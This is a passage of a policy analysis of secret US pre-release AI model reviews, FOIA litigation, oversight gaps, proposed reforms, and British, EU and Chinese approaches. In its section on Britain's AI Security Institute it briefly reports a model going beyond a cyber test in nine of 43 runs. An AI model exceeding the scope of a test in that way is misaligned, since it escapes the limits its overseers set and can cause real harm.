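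The list of trusted partners is the hardest case to decide. A thief who wanted access to Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, might find it easier to break into a small utility than into Heron's developer, Northmoor, and a full list would show which utilities to try. Yet Anthropic publicly named eleven Glasswing partners in April, so at least some companies don't mind the publicity. The government could publish the criteria, the number of partners in each industry and the names of those that agree. The 2009 presidential order on classification forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders would have no way to tell if someone kept the list secret to hide a favour to one bank.

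It is hard to find a security reason for hiding the procedure. Enemies gain nothing by knowing who hears a dispute or what happens on day 31. CAISI routinely publishes this kind of material. On 24 November it released a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps someone do a task. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked for public comments by 22 February 2027.

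The secrecy also causes problems. Semafor pointed out that companies officials didn't brief have to decide whether to join without seeing the rules. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that allied governments outside the process have to guess how the United States reviews models. California's legislators drew up their own AI standards without seeing the federal ones.

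### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo noted that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In the letter, which his office published, Budd argued that open findings help other researchers build on the government's work. He also credited CAISI with warning American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He asked the White House to let CAISI continue its mission and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published", which left the White House to decide what was possible.

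CAISI resumed publishing within six weeks of the *Journal*'s report. On 17 July it released its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page study of another Chinese model. The Kimi K3 results came out six days later, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 followed that model's release in August. There is no public evidence that Budd's letter caused this. He got part of what he wanted, but every model assessment that NIST has listed since June is of a Chinese model.

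That pattern began well before the June order. CAISI's last published assessment of an American model seems to be its December 2024 test of OpenAI's o1, done jointly with Britain when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. By May 2026 it had finished more than 40 evaluations and published only a few of them. The public had never seen most of CAISI's work on American models, so it lost less from the pause than the headlines suggested.

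The imbalance has an innocent explanation, which is that anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and write about it, while American developers usually lend CAISI their unreleased models in confidence. But the imbalance is also politically convenient, since the published comparisons show American models well ahead. A government that publishes the weaknesses of foreign products but not of domestic ones will have trouble persuading other countries that its tests are neutral.

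### The Protect Democracy case

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, including some White House offices. The agency has to release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Nothing in the order removed the right to make these requests, although Hickok wrote in June that it left no way to get information through them. So far, requests have produced little or no information.

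On 7 August the non-profit Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the framework's text and legal authority and the names of the companies taking part, and made similar requests about Gold Eagle. It did not ask for the benchmark or write to the NSA.

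The group asked for a fast answer, partly because of the risk of favouritism. It cited *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Trump took a close personal interest in how much companies gave to his political causes, and argued that nobody could rule out an effect on the reviews while the criteria stayed secret. The concern about secrecy is fair, but the group offered no evidence that a donation had changed a review.

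Agencies have ten days to decide whether to speed up a freedom of information request. On the tenth day, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied that it would need more than 20 days because it lacked the staff and money. In March, it had promised "the fullest possible disclosure" when it proposed its first freedom of information rules in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026). The science office asked the group to send its request again by another route. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security didn't reply in time.

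Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked a federal court in Washington to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records by the end of the month. Its supporting brief, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), argues mainly that the public urgently needs the records because lawmakers and businesses are making decisions that depend on them. It also points out that the June order classifies only the benchmark, not the framework, and quotes a White House official who told Axios in August that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". If that official was describing the framework accurately, it was unclassified at the time.

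The suit quickly led the science office to release 132 pages in mid-September, but officials had blacked out nearly all of them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September the group narrowed its request to four categories of records, and the two sides agreed on a schedule.

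The government gave its main answer on 30 October. The Information reported that the government declined to produce the key documents despite the September agreement. ONCD, replying for all four agencies, had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them. In such cases the government has to provide a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) went through the index item by item.

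| Records in the index | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and it is the government's best argument because judges rarely overrule officials on what would harm national security. The August remark weakens that argument, as does the fact that officials showed the framework to staff from at least six companies, who would normally need clearances to read a classified document. Officials can classify a record after someone has requested it, under stricter conditions, so the government may be within the law. Learning when it classified those seven pages would still be revealing.

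Exemption 3 covers records that some other law keeps secret. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects the threat information and defensive measures that companies share with officials. A policy that the government wrote itself does not seem to be information that a company shared.

Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. It fits the draft order quite well but a finished framework badly, because judges have long held that agencies can't use the exemption to keep a body of secret law. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington relied on similar grounds to order the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid, though that directive was unclassified.

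Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. The government argues that the trusted partners' names come from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. This is reasonable, since companies often keep such lists private. The argument is weaker for any name that officials added or struck out, because then the record shows the government's own decision.

The government also told Protect Democracy that it could not separate out a single passage for release. That is hard to believe of the seven-page framework, because its title is in the index and its definition of a covered model has been in the press since August.

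The index may reveal more than the officials who wrote it intended, because it describes the 28 messages as identifying partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The first message is dated the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. This supports reports that officials approved partners and weakens OpenAI's milder account that it only gave officials the names. The last is dated almost seven weeks after the framework, so early access through the government was a working practice in September, though the index doesn't show which models were involved or whether the NSA had designated any of them.

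The government had to identify records showing the legal basis for both programmes, and it made the odd choice of a draft order written three days after the cancelled signing ceremony. The draft includes a discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's legal advisers about authorities. The index lists no separate legal analysis of the August framework and no terms of participation for Gold Eagle.

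Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. A judge could settle much of the dispute by reading the seven pages in private, as the law allows. But the case shows how slow this check is. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in 2025 and that the Department of Education took 171 days on average to answer a simple request. Protect Democracy waited 84 days for its refusal, nearly as long as three 30-day reviews, and probably got it that quickly because it sued.

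### Who can check the NSA and the Treasury?

The Senate and House intelligence committees have the strongest claim to see everything. By law, the president must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The NSA could argue that testing a commercial product isn't an intelligence activity, but it would be unwise to dispute this with committees that help set its budget. The committees can question the director behind closed doors and ask for the results of particular tests.

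Committee members find it hard to use what they learn in public. In 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence at an open hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director said it did not, at least not knowingly. Wyden knew the answer was wrong but couldn't say so, and the public found out three months later from Edward Snowden. If committee members discovered that the NSA had treated Northmoor unfairly, they might face the same difficulty. They also have little to do with Gold Eagle, because other committees oversee most of the Treasury.

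The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has no role in the June order, as Hickok complained. It doesn't need one to audit the Treasury, where it has already found poor protection of payroll data. The NSA is harder to audit, because the GAO can't go to court to force the release of foreign intelligence records. But Congress has sometimes not asked for audits there. In 2008 David Walker, then head of the GAO, told a Senate hearing that his auditors still had office space at the NSA but didn't use it, because no requests were coming in.

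Inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate. They can read classified logs and take complaints from employees, so they have the best chance of discovering that someone deliberately slowed a test. The president appoints the NSA's inspector general, with the Senate's consent. The defense and Treasury secretaries can stop their departments' inspectors general from pursuing some national security matters, but Congress then has to be told why. Weak job security is a bigger problem. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the firings unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone. Inspectors general can also publish their audits late. A Treasury audit of the department's cyber warnings from 2023 and 2024 came out in 2026.

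The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would be little help in checking the reviewers. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. Trump removed its three Democrats in January 2025, which left one Republican, Beth Williams, whose term was due to end a year later. Without a quorum, the board can't open a formal inquiry. Its remit is also limited to counterterrorism. It could ask how the NSA uses a model to search intercepted messages for terrorists, but not whether the agency scored Heron correctly.

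If Northmoor sued, the government would argue that it had no case because a label with no duties attached harms nobody. A 1951 Supreme Court decision is a good precedent for Northmoor. It let three organisations sue after the attorney general put them on a list of communist groups without a hearing, although the list itself imposed no penalty. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled on a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell its wind farms near a navy site. The court said the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. Northmoor's claim would be weaker than that company's because it would lose less from a label.

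Speed is again the problem. Protect Democracy's brief states that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply with the June export directive, which is hardly enough time to draft a request for an emergency order.

All of these checks are also better at catching an agency that is too harsh than one that is too lenient. Northmoor will complain to everyone it can if the NSA wrongly labels Heron. But if the agency quietly lets a dangerous model through because its own hackers rely on it, the developer has no reason to object, and the hospitals at risk don't know there was a decision. An inspector general or a committee would have to look for the problem without a complaint to prompt them.

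### Comparing the remedies

De Mooy proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it:

1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?
3. Who decides which organisations get access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do about a decision it thinks is wrong?
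5. What will the public learn, and when?

Northmoor could now partly answer the first two questions, from the order and from leaks. The published answer to the fourth question seems to be "nothing".

On the first question, De Mooy suggests combining a public screening rule with secret tests. The rule could set a threshold for computing power or list capabilities, and officials would update it as the technology changed. Because computing power is a poor measure of danger, she wants it used only as a first filter. This approach would require the government to give up almost nothing, but it wouldn't prevent a biased decision about a model the rule had flagged.

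Unclassified summaries would help with that. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided, along with prompt notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. She would limit officials to a fixed set of outcomes:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited release
- a delay with an end date, while officials gather more evidence
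- a restriction under a named law

With only a handful of models a year, reporters could often guess which ones the figures described, which seems acceptable for models already on sale. The figures would also have to be complete, unlike those in the government's report on software flaws, which omits how many flaws the government kept secret.

She also wants consequences if the reviewers don't report. They would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would end the programme unless Congress renewed it. This is a sensible addition, because an agency that reports late normally faces nothing worse than a letter of complaint.

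The Federation of American Scientists proposes that outside experts assess models at federally funded research centres chosen by the Defense Department. The idea comes from FedRAMP, the government's programme for checking cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to approve it. The Federation expects the cost to be manageable because the centres already have cleared staff, secure buildings and defence contracts.

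Time may be a tighter constraint than money. The two reviews would be hard to fit into 30 days if the assessor started only after the NSA had finished, so they would have to run at the same time. The centres also depend on the NSA's parent department. Sending their reports to the intelligence committees and the NSA director simultaneously would partly make up for this, since the director couldn't then suppress an awkward finding. The criteria for trusted partners that the Federation wants NIST to publish would answer De Mooy's third question without revealing anything an attacker could use.

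An appeal would give Northmoor a reason for the decision and someone else to hear its objections, the two things it most lacks. A small panel with a member from Commerce would look fairer than the obvious venue, the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose acting head also leads the intelligence community. Only developers would appeal, and always for less restriction, so appeals would not catch decisions that are too lenient. Published figures could expose that error, so the two remedies work better together.

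Giving a civilian the final decision is the only one of these remedies that deals directly with the NSA's conflict of interest. It does nothing about secrecy, because a Commerce official can keep a list secret as easily as a general can. In June, for example, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic no details of its security concern.

Of these steps, the White House would probably achieve the most by publishing the procedure. Auditors and inspectors general mostly check whether an agency followed its own rules, as judges often do. Without published rules, a developer or a member of Congress can't tell when to go to any of them. The framework is seven pages long, so officials could black out the details of where they store models and release the rest in an afternoon.

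### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would take some of these choices away from the White House. The broadest is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which De Mooy describes as requiring transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's order and with the same weakness. The narrower AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it received a report of a serious incident.

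According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Secure AI Development Act from Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, would replace voluntary access with a compulsory NSA review, backed by penalties. This would address developers that refuse to take part. It would also give legal force to the NSA's judgment, even though the agency has its own uses for the models, so the bill would need a route of appeal and some public reporting much more than the present system does.

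All three were still proposals when these accounts appeared in August and September. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

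## How do other countries divide the work?

In Britain, a civilian institute tests frontier models, with advice from the country's signals intelligence agency. The European Union has a civilian regulator with legal powers over developers. China requires chatbots to pass a review before the public can use them. Unlike the June order, none of the three systems lets the head of an intelligence agency decide which commercial models need special treatment.

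| | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | NSA and other agencies | AI Security Institute | Developers, and the AI Office if it chooses | Developers, then officials |
| Who decides | NSA director on the label, developer on release | Developer | Developer on release, but the Commission can restrict a model | Internet regulator |
| What officials publish | The order, but not the framework | Many test results | The rules, and by law a list of the riskiest models | The rules and a list of approved services |
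| Intelligence bodies | Lead | Advise | No formal role | Police ministry helped write the rules |
| Finance bodies | Treasury helps lead the benchmark | Advise and supervise banks | No formal role | No formal role |

### Britain's testers and its spies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release. It belonged to the science department until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI is still a civilian body, but it is now much closer to Burnham, who also chairs a new cabinet committee on AI.

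The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises British organisations on defending their networks. It is part of GCHQ, which spies on foreign communications and is the closest British equivalent of the NSA. GCHQ therefore combines attack and defence, as the NSA does, and has the same reason to want powerful models for itself.

In the UK, roughly, the AI Security Institute (AISI) measures what a model can do, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses the results to warn and protect people. The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) says the NCSC and defence science agencies work closely with AISI to monitor developments and address cyber threats. AISI's findings also go to "national security partners". The NCSC also does practical work with models. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and NCSC, 2026) describes a joint centre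 that explores how to use frontier AI safely to defend government networks.

The public descriptions don't show how much GCHQ shapes a particular test. It may supply tasks, or see results that AISI never publishes. But Britain has no secret threshold and no equivalent of the "covered" label, so GCHQ has no formal decision to skew in its own favour. To delay a model's release, it would have to persuade ministers or the developer.

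AISI is also far more open than the American review. It has published results for leading American models by name, whereas CAISI's recent published assessments are all of Chinese models. On 4 August 2026, AISI published an account of its own accident with Mythos 5 in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs. AISI's cyber tests normally gave models internet access, but AISI has since stopped doing this. Testing by a civilian agency can therefore still be unsafe, though civilian status does seem to make it easier for an agency to admit a failure in public.

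AISI's weakness is that it can't compel anyone to act. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release. Nor does it guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to demand access and to halt a release.

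The committee wants the government to fill these gaps, but a new law might help less than the committee hopes. Most leading developers are in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling in Britain, but a developer could respond by launching there late or not at all. The threat of exclusion is more credible from a larger market, such as the European Union.

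### British banks and their supervisors

The British Treasury has no role in testing models. According to A&O Shearman's *BoE, FCA and HMT joint statement on AI frontier models* (2026), the Treasury issued a joint statement on 15 May with the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms' conduct. The three warned that the best models' cyber skills already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, at greater speed and lower cost.

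They told firms to make sure their boards understand the danger, to fix more flaws and fix them faster, and to keep track of the open-source software and outside suppliers they depend on. Firms should also plan for systems too old to get updates and consider whether they have the right insurance. For technical guidance, the statement refers them to the NCSC and an industry group on operational resilience.

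According to a footnote, the statement isn't meant to create new expectations, but British financial firms already have to follow binding rules on resilience, and supervisors can act against a bank that ignores them. The British authorities used their knowledge of banks to supervise banks, whereas the US Treasury jointly leads the design of a hacking test.

The British statement doesn't offer firms early access to better models, and telling a bank to patch faster is of limited use if attackers have a better model than the bank does. The Bank of England flagged the risks from frontier models again in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The NCSC has warned that Britain should be ready for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years.

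The Budget also provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement doesn't give AISI's share.

### The Huawei evaluation centre

Britain has reviewed some commercial technology with the help of its intelligence agencies. In 2010 Huawei, a Chinese company selling equipment to British telephone networks, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, who held high-level British security clearances. They read Huawei's source code to look for flaws.

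In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect supervising itself. The government responded by creating an oversight board, led first by a senior GCHQ official and later by the head of the NCSC. The board included people from Huawei and the telephone companies. Accountants checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not controlling the centre, and from 2015 the board published an annual report.

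The first few reports were reassuring. In 2018 the board said it could give only "limited assurance" that the risks were under control, and in 2019 it reported more serious problems and almost no progress on the old ones. In one product, the staff found 70 complete copies of a common encryption library, in four versions, some of them old and vulnerable. The NCSC blamed poor engineering for these defects and did not believe that the Chinese state had planted them.

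The centre also had trouble confirming that the source code its staff read was the code used in British networks. A separate program turns source code into the machine instructions that the equipment runs. The staff should have been able to repeat this step and get the same instructions, but for years they mostly couldn't.

AI reviewers have an easier version of this problem. If the NSA tests Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, it can record a digital fingerprint of the weights and compare it with the fingerprint of the version its developer, Northmoor, later sells. But a match would not show that Northmoor had kept the same safeguards around the model, and much of the danger depends on those safeguards.

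In July 2020 ministers banned British networks from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The centre's findings mattered less to that decision than its reputation might suggest, because the government already knew about the defects when it agreed in January to let Huawei supply a limited part of the network. New American sanctions then cut Huawei off from many of its chip suppliers, and the government changed its mind because the NCSC doubted it could vouch for equipment built with untested replacement chips.

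The reports are good evidence that an intelligence agency can help publish yearly criticism of a named company's product without giving attackers a list of unpatched flaws. The board described the kinds of defect but left out the details. The White House could publish similar reports on models after their release.

Britain's review of Huawei equipment is an imperfect comparison for the NSA's review of AI models. British officials had little reason to protect a Chinese supplier's reputation, while the NSA would be criticising American companies whose products it uses. Huawei had to cooperate to keep selling to British networks, but an American developer can legally refuse the review. Staff at the Banbury centre looked for flaws to report to Huawei for repair. A model's hacking skill is not a defect in that sense, and many customers want it. The centre also had years to study the equipment,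 and the NSA has at most 30 days.

GCHQ also still had a conflict of interest. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA, GCHQ's closest partner, had broken into Huawei's servers, partly to learn how to spy on the company's foreign customers. A flaw that the Banbury centre found in Huawei's equipment could have helped with such spying. There is no public evidence that anyone misused the centre's work in this way, and the board's membership would have made it harder to hide a delay in fixing a flaw.

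### The European Union's legal powers

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises developers under the AI Act of 2024. The Act puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

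The developer can argue that its model is not so risky after all. If the Commission disagrees, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in this category. Northmoor has neither a right of appeal nor a public list under the June order.

Developers of these models have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Britain has no such reporting duty. In the United States, Trump's Super Intelligence Force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, but the force has no independent power over companies.

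Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

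Developers don't need the AI Office's approval before they launch a model. Those that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to send the office a report on a model's risks, normally by the time they release it, so the office would often see the report before it could test the model. Its legal powers also depend on a model reaching the European market, so they may not cover one offered only to American organisations.

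Intelligence agencies have no formal part in the EU's system because EU treaties leave national security to member countries. This avoids the NSA's conflict of interest, but it leaves the AI Office without its own hackers or routine access to secrets about foreign attackers. Ropes & Gray expects the difference between Europe's compulsory rules and America's voluntary review to make compliance harder for companies that work in both places. A developer could face an EU test based on training computation and general risk, and an American one based on secret hacking tasks.

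### China's filing system

China comes closest to the compulsory licence that section 3(c) of the June order rules out. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a public AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Provincial officials review the application before the national office does. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had listed 346 services that completed the process.

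The review mainly tests what a chatbot will say, so a model could easily pass and still be very good at hacking into hospital computer systems. Under a February 2024 technical document, developers should draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank and show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Forbidden content includes discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and incitement to overthrow the socialist system.

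The procedure is clearer than the American one in that developers know the pass marks. But it gives the government control over political speech, and publishing the rules doesn't stop officials from rejecting an answer as politically unacceptable.

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, was one of seven bodies that issued the 2023 rules, but China's main civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, was not. The intelligence ministry has a more direct interest in a 2021 rule that requires companies to report flaws in their network products to the government within 48 hours. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that the reporting system gave bodies linked to the ministry access to those flaws. Critics of Gold Eagle fear that information will pass from defenders to spies in a similar way.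 Gold Eagle is voluntary, however, so companies can decline to take part, which Chinese companies can't do under the 2021 rule.

### Would a foreign developer go to the NSA?

The June order doesn't limit the review to American companies, but foreign companies might have reason to stay away. Ropes & Gray warns that handing a model to an American signals intelligence agency could raise data sovereignty and national security concerns in the developer's own country. For example, a French company that sells to its country's defence ministry would have to explain why the NSA had been studying its best model.

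A foreign developer would also have less to gain than Northmoor. One source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces". That matters a lot to a company with federal contracts and headquarters in California. A foreign developer would mainly want access to American customers, and so far nobody has made the review a condition of selling to them.

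Officials have other ways of dealing with Chinese models, such as limits on who may buy or use them. The consultant Joseph Hoefer told Axios that officials were still negotiating this separately. As a result, the NSA will probably review mostly American models and have to learn about foreign ones after release, like everyone else.

### Can an ally test an American model?

In September 2026 the United States showed how much AISI depends on American goodwill. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) relays a *Politico* report that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) that this was the first time AISI had been left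 out of the tests before an Anthropic release.

A senior official told *Politico* that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This is partly reasonable, because each extra tester is another place a model could leak from, and AISI's accident in July probably weakened its case. But British hospitals run much of the same software as American ones. AISI also has far more money than CAISI and long experience with these models, so making it wait removes one of the best chances of catching a mistake in the American tests.

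The White House then reversed its decision, and on 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. But Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so AISI probably waited at least a month for that model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted, and suggest it do more to support private testing companies and research.

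No published rule prevents the White House from making the same request again. The August framework is unpublished and may or may not bar such sharing. Mitchell reported that it was also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

Whether AISI counts as a trusted partner affects the timing of the American review. Suppose Northmoor wants to lend Heron to AISI on 30 January, the same day the NSA gets it. Under the June order, the government's early access ends when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. If AISI is one of them, the NSA's 30 days would end as soon as they began. Otherwise, the order allows both tests to run at once. A sentence in the framework that treated allied testers separately from banks and utilities would solve this.

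Meanwhile, allies are making agreements with each other. In May 2026 AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to share insights and develop common testing methods, according to the UK government. Two days after the *Telegraph*'s report, Britain and Canada renewed a similar partnership, which may include joint evaluations (the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026)). These agreements let governments share what they learn, but to get access to a model, each government still needs the developer's consent, and in practice perhaps Washington's.

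The British-Canadian agreement sends sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The NSA could use the same channels to tell GCHQ how Heron scored. That might be the quickest way to warn an ally, and the two agencies have trusted each other with more sensitive secrets for decades. But AISI could not publish results that GCHQ had received in confidence, so if allies rely more on the NSA's tests, the British public will probably learn less from AISI about American models.
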